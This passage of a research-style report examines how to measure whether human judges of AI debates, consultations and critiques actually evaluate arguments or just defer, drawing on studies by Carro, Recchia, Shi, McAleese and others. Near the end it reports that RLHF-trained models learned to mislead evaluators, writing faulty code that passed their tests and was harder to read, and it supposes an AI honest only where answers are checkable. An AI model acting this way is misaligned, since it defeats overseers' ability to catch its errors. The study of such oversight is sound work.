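Neither of Carro and colleagues' two groups improved significantly when tested separately. After correction for multiple tests, the *p*-values were 1.0 for judges with the true general belief and 0.163 for the others. The correction was severe, since 0.163 is about 22 times the uncorrected value of 0.007 that McNemar's exact test gives for the second group. The uncorrected result is some evidence that debate helped the second group. The evidence that it helped them more than the first group is weaker, because the 16-point difference between the two gains has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 35.

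Judges with the false general belief also finished at 44.4% accuracy, no better than guessing. If all 36 who started out wrong had come to doubt their answers and guessed, about 18 would have ended up right, but only 13 did. Debate seems to have improved this group's accuracy, but not enough to make its judgments reliable.

Such gains are hard to interpret even in large groups. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, asked visitors the same question before and after they read a rebuttal, and 6,261 people answered both times. Those whose initial views were least accurate improved most, but they also had the most room to improve, and part of the change was probably regression to the mean. The respondents were also unusual, since fewer than 1% of the 858,016 people invited completed both surveys.

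### Do unsure judges gain more?

Unsure judges should be easier to persuade, which could help or harm them depending on which debater persuades them. To test whether unsure judges gain more than confident ones, Carro and colleagues combined the judges who read a debate alone with those who read one before discussing it with others. They then split this group by confidence before the debate, trying cut-offs of 50, 70 and the group's median.

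At all three cut-offs, the less confident judges gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more from the debate than the more confident judges did. None of these differences was significant (all *p*-values were above 0.15). The agreement between the three results adds little evidence, because they come from the same people divided in slightly different ways. An experimenter would need more than 2,000 judges in each group to detect a difference of 4 points reliably, and Carro and colleagues had a little over 200 altogether.

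### Keeping only confident verdicts

Judges' confidence *after* a debate may be more useful, because it could help an overseer decide which verdicts to accept. The overseer accepts verdicts at or above a confidence threshold and treats the rest as undecided. A higher threshold should make the accepted verdicts more accurate, but there will be fewer of them.

In the same combined group, Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of all verdicts were correct. Accuracy was 74.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% among those with at least 85. Of all verdicts, 27.6% met the higher threshold.

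These percentages fit 133 correct verdicts out of 217 overall, and 45 correct out of the 60 that met the stricter threshold. The 157 rejected verdicts would then have been 56% correct, compared with 75% of those kept. The 95% confidence interval for this 19-point difference is about 6 to 32 points, so confidence probably does help to identify correct verdicts, but how much is uncertain. Khan and colleagues earlier found that human judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, and that debate was more accurate than consultancy at every threshold they tried. However, Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment gave contrary results on confidence.

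A confidence threshold that works for debates may fail for another kind of AI help, such as consultancies. Carro and colleagues' judges were more confident after consultancies than after debates, although fewer of them were right. An overseer who applied the debate threshold to consultancies would accept many verdicts but might gain little accuracy.

Overseers also couldn't have used confidence to identify the debate judges who held the false general belief about the topic. After the debate, these judges had an average confidence of 70 and were right 44% of the time, while judges with the true general belief averaged 66 and were right 70% of the time. An overseer who set a confidence threshold could therefore keep many of the judges they would most like to exclude.

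Some or all of the threshold's benefit may come from confident judges who already knew the answer before the debate. An experimenter could check by applying a confidence threshold to the pre-debate judgments, set to keep the same share of them. If 75% of those were also correct, the debate would have added nothing to the reliability of the confident verdicts.

### Choosing judges, weighting them and passing questions on

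How an overseer should handle the undecided questions depends on whether anyone else can answer them. Suppose a panel of experts would get 95% of 1,000 questions right. If the overseer keeps the 276 most confident verdicts and sends the other 724 questions to the experts, there will be about 105 mistakes. Choosing the 276 verdicts at random instead would result in about 143. Sending all 1,000 questions to the experts would result in only 50 mistakes but take more of their time.

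Such experts may not exist for the questions debate is meant for. The overseer could ask for a longer debate or more judges, or discard the undecided questions. Discarding them is risky if the remaining verdicts become training data, because judges are probably most confident about easy questions. An AI system trained only on those verdicts would get little feedback on hard questions.

Weighting allows an overseer to use the less confident verdicts without treating them as equally reliable. If several judges make independent mistakes, the best weight for each verdict is

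ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability that the verdict is right. With a probability of 75%, the weight is 1.10, and with 56% it is 0.24. One confident judge would then count for as much as four or five less confident ones. But these weights depend heavily on small differences in accuracy. If the less confident judges were really right 52% of the time, a confident one should count for almost 14 of them, and if they were right 60% of the time, for fewer than three.

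An overseer choosing which judges to recruit should look at their final accuracy rather than how much debate improved it. Judges with the false general belief gained 24 points from debate but still finished 26 points behind the others. A large gain is evidence that debate helps a certain kind of person, but it is a poor reason to rely on that person's verdicts. On questions where nobody knows which general belief is true, an overseer can't recruit only people who hold the true one.

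Choosing judges by their past results is more practical, but it takes many results per judge. If 68 equally good judges, each right 60% of the time, answered seven questions each, about 11 of them would get at least six right by luck. An overseer who hired those 11 would expect them to be right at least 86% of the time, but on new questions they would be right about 60% of the time. The overseer can avoid this overestimate by choosing judges on one set of questions and measuring their accuracy on another. A confidence threshold picked because it gave the best result also needs to be tested on separate questions.

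Selecting judges by their final confidence can also exaggerate the gain from a debate. Carro and colleagues' combined group was about 47% accurate beforehand, and its most confident verdicts afterwards were 75% accurate. Subtracting the first figure from the second would suggest a gain of about 28 points, twice the group's actual gain of about 14, because only the first figure includes the judges whom the debate left unsure. To find out what the debate did for the 60 confident judges, an experimenter would have to compare their final verdicts with their own first answers. Even that would describe only judges who ended up confident, and nobody can identify them before the debate starts. To learn whom debate will help, an experimenter has to group judges by what they believed, and how sure they were, before they read it.

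## Is the improvement better judgment, or prior knowledge and deference?

People sometimes answer more accurately with an AI system's help than either they or the system can alone. A person can get this result without evaluating any arguments, by answering the questions they know and copying the AI's answers to the rest. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that people can tell the system's good answers from its bad ones.

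### How copying can beat both the person and the AI

Suppose a judge faces 100 two-choice questions, knows the answers to 40 and has no idea about the other 60. An AI system answers 80% of each group correctly.

| Questions | AI right | AI wrong | Judge right alone | Judge right after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge knows the answer (40) | 32 | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Judge has no idea (60) | 48 | 12 | 30 | 48 |
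| All (100) | 80 | 20 | 70 | 88 |

The judge scores 70% alone, the AI scores 80%, and the two together score 88%. In general, if the judge knows a share *k* of the answers and the AI is right on a share *a* of every kind of question, the combined accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*) × *a*,

which beats the AI by *k* × (1 − *a*). That is 8 points here, but it would be only 2 points if the AI were right 95% of the time. It would be zero if the AI already knew everything the judge knows.

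An unaided baseline, which Carro and colleagues describe as a control for judges who already know the answer, doesn't expose the copying. The judge's 18-point gain over that baseline is real, and its update rates look excellent. It ended up right on 24 of the 30 questions it first got wrong, a beneficial update rate of 80%, and wrong on 6 of the 70 it first got right, a harmful update rate of 9%.

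To detect the copying, an experimenter needs the judge's first answer, the judge's confidence in it, and the AI's answer. The AI got 20 questions wrong. Working alone, the judge answered 14 of them correctly, 8 with certainty and 6 while unsure. After copying, the judge still got those 8 right but got all 12 of the unsure questions wrong. A judge who was evaluating the AI's arguments should catch some of those 12 mistakes.

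### A promising result from 2022

Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment is the best-known case in which people with an AI assistant scored higher than both the assistant alone and people without it. The assistant was an early chat model, far weaker than current ones, and every question had four options. The last row of the table applies the formula above to the published scores, after correcting people's unaided accuracy for guessing.

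| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Predicted for people who answer or copy | 75.6% | 72.0% |

The prediction almost exactly matches what people achieved on the exam questions, though this is partly luck. If participants could get the AI to answer as well as it did with the best prompting method, copying its answers would have produced scores of about 80% on the exam questions and 77% on the stories. If the AI tended to fail on the same questions as the people, copying would have produced lower scores. The calculation shows that people could have scored this well without evaluating the AI's reasoning, but it doesn't show that they did.

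Participants said they tested the AI by asking for separate facts before asking for an answer, resetting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself, and requesting quotations they could look up in the story. Bowman and colleagues thought these strategies helped, but they also saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident. The researchers concluded that such experiments were feasible, but did not claim that chatting with an AI was a satisfactory way to oversee one.

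In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, participants had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. It did not appear on the story questions, where participants had no time to read the whole text and so could rarely know the answer in advance. Recchia and colleagues concluded that participants probably did well on the exam questions partly because they answered from knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the AI.

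The link between long conversations and wrong answers is suggestive, but people also talk longer about hard questions, so the link would appear even if every message helped. Asking participants for an answer and a confidence rating before each conversation would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Bowman and colleagues measured unaided accuracy on a separate set of 100 questions, so nobody can tell which of the assisted questions a participant already knew.

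### Taking away the judge's knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge could contribute little. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had answered three of each person's four correctly.

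Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the AI, a gain of 16 points in an ordinary before-and-after comparison. But someone who accepted the AI's direct answer every time would have been right 75% of the time, a statistically significant difference from 71% (*p* = 0.007).

Participants' own knowledge helped little here. Even on the questions where they said they were doing more than guessing, they had been right only 60% of the time, so overruling the AI on a hunch usually made their answers worse.

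Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong, or 38%. The overall figure of 71% implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where the AI's direct answer was right. By the log-odds measure, a conversation multiplied the odds that participants gave the AI's answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. So participants weren't copying the AI blindly, but conversations still moved them towards its wrong answers.

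Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants had overcome a wrong answer. In 20 of them, the AI simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or both. That is real evaluation, although it might not work on an AI system that answers consistently.

Half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. These arguments made them less deferential. The conversation and arguments together multiplied the odds they gave the AI's answer by about 3, compared with 5 for the other participants. They were also more accurate when the AI was wrong (*p* < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without,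 which was not a significant difference. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so an improvement on those questions is easy to miss in the overall figure.

Participants who had not seen both arguments had better Brier scores. They trusted the AI more, which improves the score when the AI is right 75% of the time. An experimenter who looked only at Brier scores would have preferred the more deferential group.

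### Recording three judgments per question

People with seven minutes and no outside sources may have little choice but to trust the AI. For their main study, Recchia and colleagues therefore hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and could search the web. The subjects were the same except that surgery replaced general medicine. For each question, participants moved a probability slider three times:

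1. after reading the question and the two possible answers;
2. after reading GPT-4's answer and its reasons;
3. after about 20 minutes of online research, without using other AI systems.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also received a list of AI-written research suggestions. One question asked for the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the suggestions included looking up the two candidate words for "cry".

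The suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The middle judgment separates the effect of reading the AI's answer from the effect of checking it. In the group without suggestions, the log-odds of the right answer rose by about 1.17 in total, and roughly two-thirds of that rise came during the research. The rise during research may not reflect successful checking, because when GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it and again after researching it. GPT-4 was usually right, so research that mostly strengthened people's belief in its answers could still bring them closer to the truth on average.

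Participants' notes help explain this. Many looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and took that as confirmation. One found a legal question hard to follow and had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", since the AI was usually right. Recchia and colleagues distinguish two tendencies that could be involved. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief, in this case that the AI was probably right.

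Another ten people answered the same questions with web search but no AI help. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Participants' first judgments were only slightly better than chance, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute to the AI a gain of about 20 points that people achieved with web search alone. The first judgment is the wrong baseline when participants get both an AI answer and 20 minutes of research. The ten were not randomly assigned, though, and with so few people the true figure could easily be anywhere from 64% to 82%.

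Their scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answers without suggestions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. This would fit with the same AI answers pulling people towards the AI's own score of 75%, helping the weakest researchers and holding back the strongest.

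### Why the results must be split by whether the AI was right

Deferring to the AI makes judges more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Their average accuracy mixes the two effects in proportions that depend on how often the AI is right, which the experimenter may have chosen.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people could consult a chatbot while solving reasoning problems. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some problems and wrong answers to others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, a chatbot that was right half the time would raise average accuracy by 5 points, and one that was right 90% of the time would raise it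 by 21, although people's judgment would be no better with the second chatbot. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even though the chatbot was often wrong.

Averages can also hide a loss completely. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They took the most common answer from three people as the human verdict. They tested two kinds of help. One showed people up to three possible answers with reasons. The other divided the task into parts, and the AI filled in most of them.

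| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers with reasons | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Task divided into parts | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Without help, the human verdict was right and the AI (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet) was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. When people saw the possible answers, this fell to about 7%. Some of the mistakes people no longer caught directly concerned safety. On one set of detailed, unsafe plans, people recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions and don't prove that the help caused the differences.

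If the experimenter has recorded a first answer, the split can be finer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme for the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first:

| First answer | AI's answer | Person keeps first answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

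When the person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer can't be used to tell whether the person relied on the AI. According to a comparison in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), the traditional approach still counts it as over-reliance whenever the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are all wrong, even though the person may have ignored the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes the person's own earlier prediction in its definition of the problem, partly because researchers can't otherwise calculate how well an ideal combination of the person and the AI would have done.

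Even this scheme needs confidence ratings. In the invented example, the copying judge started with the right answer on 14 of the questions the AI got wrong and kept that answer on 8 of them. This self-reliance rate of 57% could suggest that the judge resisted some bad advice, but the judge never considered the advice on those 8 questions.

Some kinds of help make people more accurate when the AI is right without making them detectably less accurate when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of AI-written sentences, using only cases where an AI fact-checker was unsure. When people saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5%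 without help. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the fact-checker was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

Jain and colleagues also tried showing people two opposing verdicts, each with its reasoning, like a one-round debate. This format didn't mislead people when the fact-checker was wrong, but it also didn't help them when the fact-checker was right. They may have ignored what they were shown.

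### Always accepting the AI's answer as a baseline

One useful baseline is the accuracy of a judge who always accepts the AI's answer, which an experimenter can calculate without recruiting anyone. In Recchia and colleagues' studies this was 75%, and no group of participants beat it overall. A rise from 55% to 71% therefore does not by itself show a success for human judgment, because participants would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

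The usual consultancy comparison doesn't test this, because a judge who always deferred to an assigned consultant would score only 50%, which almost any sensible procedure can beat. In real use, an AI system would normally argue for the answer it considers best. Researchers call this open consultancy, and it is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any oversight procedure had beaten open consultancy with a leading AI model.

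A debate judge cannot copy the AI in the same way, because the AI argues for both answers. But the experimenter can ask the model directly which answer is right and compare its accuracy with the judges'. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI models given the whole story were right 92.5% of the time, compared with 88% for people judging debates, so accepting a model's answer would probably have been more accurate than holding the debate.

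Judges may also defer to an answer that nobody has shown them. A judge deciding whether a powerful AI system is telling the truth about its goals can easily guess what the system would say. If the judge has found it reliable on other subjects, they may lean towards believing it before the debate begins. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing for this by showing judges the AI's answer first and checking whether the oversight procedure still works.

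### Isn't it reasonable to defer to an AI that is usually right?

Deferring to an AI is often rational. If you know nothing about Lojban and the AI is right 75% of the time, the best policy is to accept its answer every time. Accepting its answer on a random three-quarters of the questions and choosing the other answer on the rest would lower your accuracy to 62.5%. People defer to doctors and lawyers for similar reasons. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of Shaw and Nave's research, accepts that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people.

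This defends the participants well, but it is a weak argument for deference as a method of oversight. Someone who just wants an answer benefits from an AI that is right 75% of the time. An overseer has to find the 25% of answers that are wrong, and one who always defers finds none of them. If a developer trained the AI on that overseer's verdicts, the training would reward wrong answers as much as correct ones, so the overseer would contribute nothing to it.

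The argument for deferring also depends on knowing how often the AI is right. Recchia and colleagues had an answer key, so they could tell participants that the AI was right most of the time. An overseer without one would have to rely on the AI's record on easier questions, which may not carry over to harder ones. That record would be especially misleading if the AI were honest only where people could check its answers.

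Deference is more defensible when the overseer decides in advance which answers to accept from the AI and which to send to people, who judge them independently. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used human verdicts otherwise. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could see the evidence the AI had found. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

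Shi and colleagues had less success on their wider range of tasks. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI, whichever was better. The AI's confidence was not a good enough guide to its mistakes. Dividing the work by confidence also leaves a gap in oversight, because people never see the answers that the AI gets wrong with confidence.

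## How is unaided judgment measured when the help is a critique?

A critique usually concerns one long answer, such as a program, a summary or a proof, and the judge (here called the reviewer) has to find its flaws. A single verdict is a poor record of what the reviewer knew before reading the critique, because someone who rejects a faulty program may have found its worst bug or may have objected to a line that was fine. The baseline therefore lists the flaws the reviewer finds alone, the severity of each, and any false alarms (criticisms of things that aren't wrong).

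Two figures summarise such a list:

recall = known flaws reported ÷ all known flaws

precision = valid criticisms ÷ all criticisms reported.

Experimenters need to measure both the flaws a reviewer finds and the false alarms the reviewer raises, since a reviewer could find every flaw by objecting to every line, or avoid false alarms by hardly objecting to anything. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) gives examples from scientific peer review. One reviewer overlooks a missing comparison, and another alleges a data leak that the reviewed paper's records rule out. A longer list of criticisms would help only the first review, because the second needs one removed.

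### Comparing reviewers with and without help

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check court files from debt cases in which the debtor had not responded. The students had ten minutes per case to decide whether the file met each of seven legal requirements, such as evidence for the date of the last payment. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work alone or with an AI system that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the relevant passages.

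The counts in the table are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Each group made 1,428 decisions, 89 of them on defective files.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 67 | 75 |
| False alarms | 145 | 77 |
| Recall | 75% | 84% |
| Precision | 32% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 93.6% |

Accuracy alone would be a bad measure here, because a student who approved everything would have been 93.8% accurate, slightly better than the students with AI help, while finding no defects. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The students with AI help found only eight more defects, and six of those concerned one requirement, that the creditor not ask for more than the original complaint did.

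The time limit may also have affected recall. When time ran out, the website recorded any unfinished requirement as met, so a defect that a student never reached counted as missed. Students with AI help were about 26% faster and may simply have reached more defects. An experimenter can check this by recording unfinished requirements separately.

In Google DeepMind's research on rater assistance (AI help for people who evaluate AI outputs), Jain and colleagues also used a separate unaided group, which they ran at the same time as nine groups with different kinds of help. On sentences where their AI fact-checker had low confidence, the unaided group was right 69.3% of the time, and the group given its search results and selected quotations was right 73.3% of the time.

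That advantage was gone when the researchers later returned to the same pool of people, who had more practice by then. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and people who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than people working alone. If the researchers had compared the later aided raters with the earlier unaided ones, they would have credited the AI with improvement that came from practice.

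### Reviewing the same answer twice

With separate groups, nobody knows which flaws a particular reviewer would have found alone. Worledge and colleagues counted over-reliance by looking for cases where an aided student accepted a wrong recommendation and an unaided student got the same requirement right. But those were different people, and the first student might have made the mistake anyway. To find out, the experimenter has to have the same person review the same answer twice:

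1. The experimenter chooses answers with known flaws, has experts rate the severity of each flaw, and mixes in some answers with no known flaws.
2. The reviewer works alone under a time limit, noting where each suspected flaw is, why it is wrong and how serious it is.
3. The software locks these notes.
4. A random half of the reviewers see the AI critique. The others get the same extra time without it.
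5. Everyone submits a revised list, adding or withdrawing criticisms as they see fit.
6. Graders who don't know which lists came from aided reviewers compare them with the known flaws.

The control group in step 4 shows how many flaws people find just by looking again. Locking the notes may change how people respond to the critique, as with any early commitment.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered trial much like this one, with 50 students. Each student will lock in a first review, then receive either AI feedback prepared in advance or equal extra time. The researchers will count major issues found, false major concerns and harmful changes. Counting harmful changes requires the locked review, since a final list doesn't show what the reviewer deleted.

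### A worked example

Suppose a shop's billing program has ten known flaws, two of them severe. A reviewer working alone reports six problems. Four are real, including one of the severe flaws (the program applies discounts twice), and two are false alarms.

The AI critique lists eight problems. Six are real, but the reviewer had already found three of them, and the three new ones are minor. The other two are false. One is a warning that the program will crash if a customer's basket is empty, although an earlier line handles empty baskets.

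The reviewer adds two of the new flaws and accepts the false warning about empty baskets. The critique doesn't mention the double discount, so the reviewer decides it must be intentional and deletes it.

| | Reviewer alone | AI critique | Reviewer after critique | First two lists combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| False alarms | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Recall | 40% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
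| Precision | 67% | 75% | 63% | 64% |
| Severe flaws found | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Recall has risen by 10 percentage points, but the reviewer has dropped a severe flaw while adding two minor ones and a false alarm. Copying the critique, or merging the two lists without reading them, would have given better recall and precision than the revised review. An experiment on critiques should therefore report the recall and precision of both alternatives alongside the unaided baseline, just as a debate experiment should report the accuracy of always accepting the AI's answer.

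The locked notes also show how well the reviewer evaluated the critique. This reviewer accepted two of the three new valid criticisms and one of the two false ones. Over many reviews, an experimenter can compare the rates at which reviewers accept valid and false criticisms. If the rates are about equal, the reviewers can't tell the two apart, even if their recall improves.

People can fail to pick the right answer even when the AI provides it. Shi and colleagues showed people several possible answers from an AI. On questions about deception, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

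### Which flaws count?

Planting flaws gives the experimenter an answer key, but the results depend on what the experimenter thought to plant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would have made the systems look more thorough than they are. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the 71% measures only recall.

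An answer key is also rarely complete. If a reviewer finds a real flaw that nobody planted, a strict grader will count it as a false alarm. To avoid this, experts have to evaluate each criticism that isn't in the key. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists evaluated the criticisms in reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The top-rated human reviewers' criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time. Those of three AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often, but the AI reviewers raised more significant issues. This method measures precision without planted flaws, but it can't measure recall because nobody knows how many flaws all the reviewers missed.

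Asking people which reviews they prefer is easier but much less informative. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents rated AI reviews as better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also more likely to contain technical errors. These ratings don't measure how many errors either kind of review caught.

### Does the critique add to the reviewer's own search?

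A reviewer who receives a list of flaws may check those and not look for others. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) with 29 developers and small programs containing planted issues. Most of the developers reviewed two or three programs, each under a different condition: with no help, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that pointed out every planted issue.

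Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues whether they worked alone or started from ChatGPT's review. Yet ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the issues on average. If the developers had searched as well as they did alone, and the issues they missed had been unrelated to those ChatGPT missed, they would have found about 70%.

ChatGPT may have mostly found issues that the developers would have found anyway, or the developers may have searched less once they had its review. Tufano and colleagues favour the second explanation, because developers who started from ChatGPT's review concentrated on the places it mentioned. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working without the review. Notes from the same developers on the same programs, locked before they saw the review, would have settled the question by showing which issues they could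 find alone. The researchers suggest showing the automated review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments.

The developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. This made their final reviews longer, but the extra issues were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity on a three-point scale, and the planted issues averaged 2.2, while ChatGPT's additional ones averaged 1.6. An experimenter who only counted issues would have concluded that ChatGPT helped a great deal.

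ChatGPT has improved a lot since then, so its 42% is out of date. The test with complete reviews is more relevant to current systems. Developers who received a complete review usually reported all the planted issues, but they didn't save any time because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. False comments add to that work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes. Developers in that study acted on many automated comments, but they also reported faulty and irrelevant ones and took longer on average to close each proposal.

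### Earlier experiments at OpenAI

In the first large experiment on AI critiques, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. One summary, for example, described a story as set in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. For each summary, one person looked for flaws alone, which provided the unaided baseline, and a different person looked for flaws with up to eight AI critiques. The researchers set no time limit and asked reviewers to be thorough.

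Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Reviewers found it 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them. Saunders and colleagues worried that reviewers might be accepting whatever the AI suggested, so the writers of these summaries also judged whether each of the reviewers' criticisms was valid. The share judged valid hardly changed, at 73% without the critiques and 71% with them.

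Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and similar precision implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Whether the extra valid criticisms are worth the extra invalid ones depends on how much harm the invalid ones do. In training data, an invalid criticism would teach a model to avoid something that was fine.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using a model called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This check made the bugs harder for AI critics to catch than a random selection would have been. They also used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already caught, which were easier for people to find.

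Contractors from the same pool wrote reviews either alone or starting from a prefilled CriticGPT critique, whose comments they could keep, edit or delete. Nobody reviewed a program alone and then revised that review after seeing a critique, so the experiment can't show which bugs a contractor learned about from the critique. On ChatGPT's own bugs, contractors with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than those working alone. They also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

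McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search step that normally picks the best of many critiques, on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This is decent evidence that the first raters had missed real flaws, but the gap between the two figures overstates the effect of reading a critique. The answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem probably contained more flaws than average, and some second raters may have accepted false criticisms.

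### When the answers become more convincing

An unaided baseline also depends on which AI system wrote the answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people evaluate answers from a model before and after it is trained with RLHF. The evaluators received no critiques, so all their judgments were unaided. The same people judged answers from both versions of the model but never saw the same question twice. They had three minutes for each question about a long text and ten minutes for each program.

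RLHF made the answers more convincing but hardly any more correct. Evaluators approved wrong programs 29.6% of the time before RLHF and 47.9% afterwards. On the reading questions, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Evaluators' recall, in the sense used for critiques, fell even though they put in at least as much effort as before.

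In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that also passed the evaluators' own tests, and its code became harder to read.

Planted flaws may miss this problem, because inserting a bug into ordinary code doesn't make the rest of the program harder to check. A baseline measured on such code could overestimate how many flaws people would find alone in the work of a model trained to please them. Comparing that baseline with aided review of the model's answers might then make a useful critique appear to do nothing. The unaided and aided reviews need to cover answers from the same version of the model.

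## What does discussion among judges add to their independent judgments?

An overseer who doubts one judge's verdict can ask several judges. They can vote independently or talk first, which researchers call deliberation. Talking could help more because a judge who noticed a false claim can point it out to the others, but judges can also spread mistakes this way. Once they have talked, their answers are no longer independent evidence, and it is hard to tell what each judge knew beforehand. Experimenters therefore have each judge record an answer before the discussion starts.

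### What a vote adds when nobody talks

Suppose that three judges each have a probability *p* of being right about a question, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

majority accuracy = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

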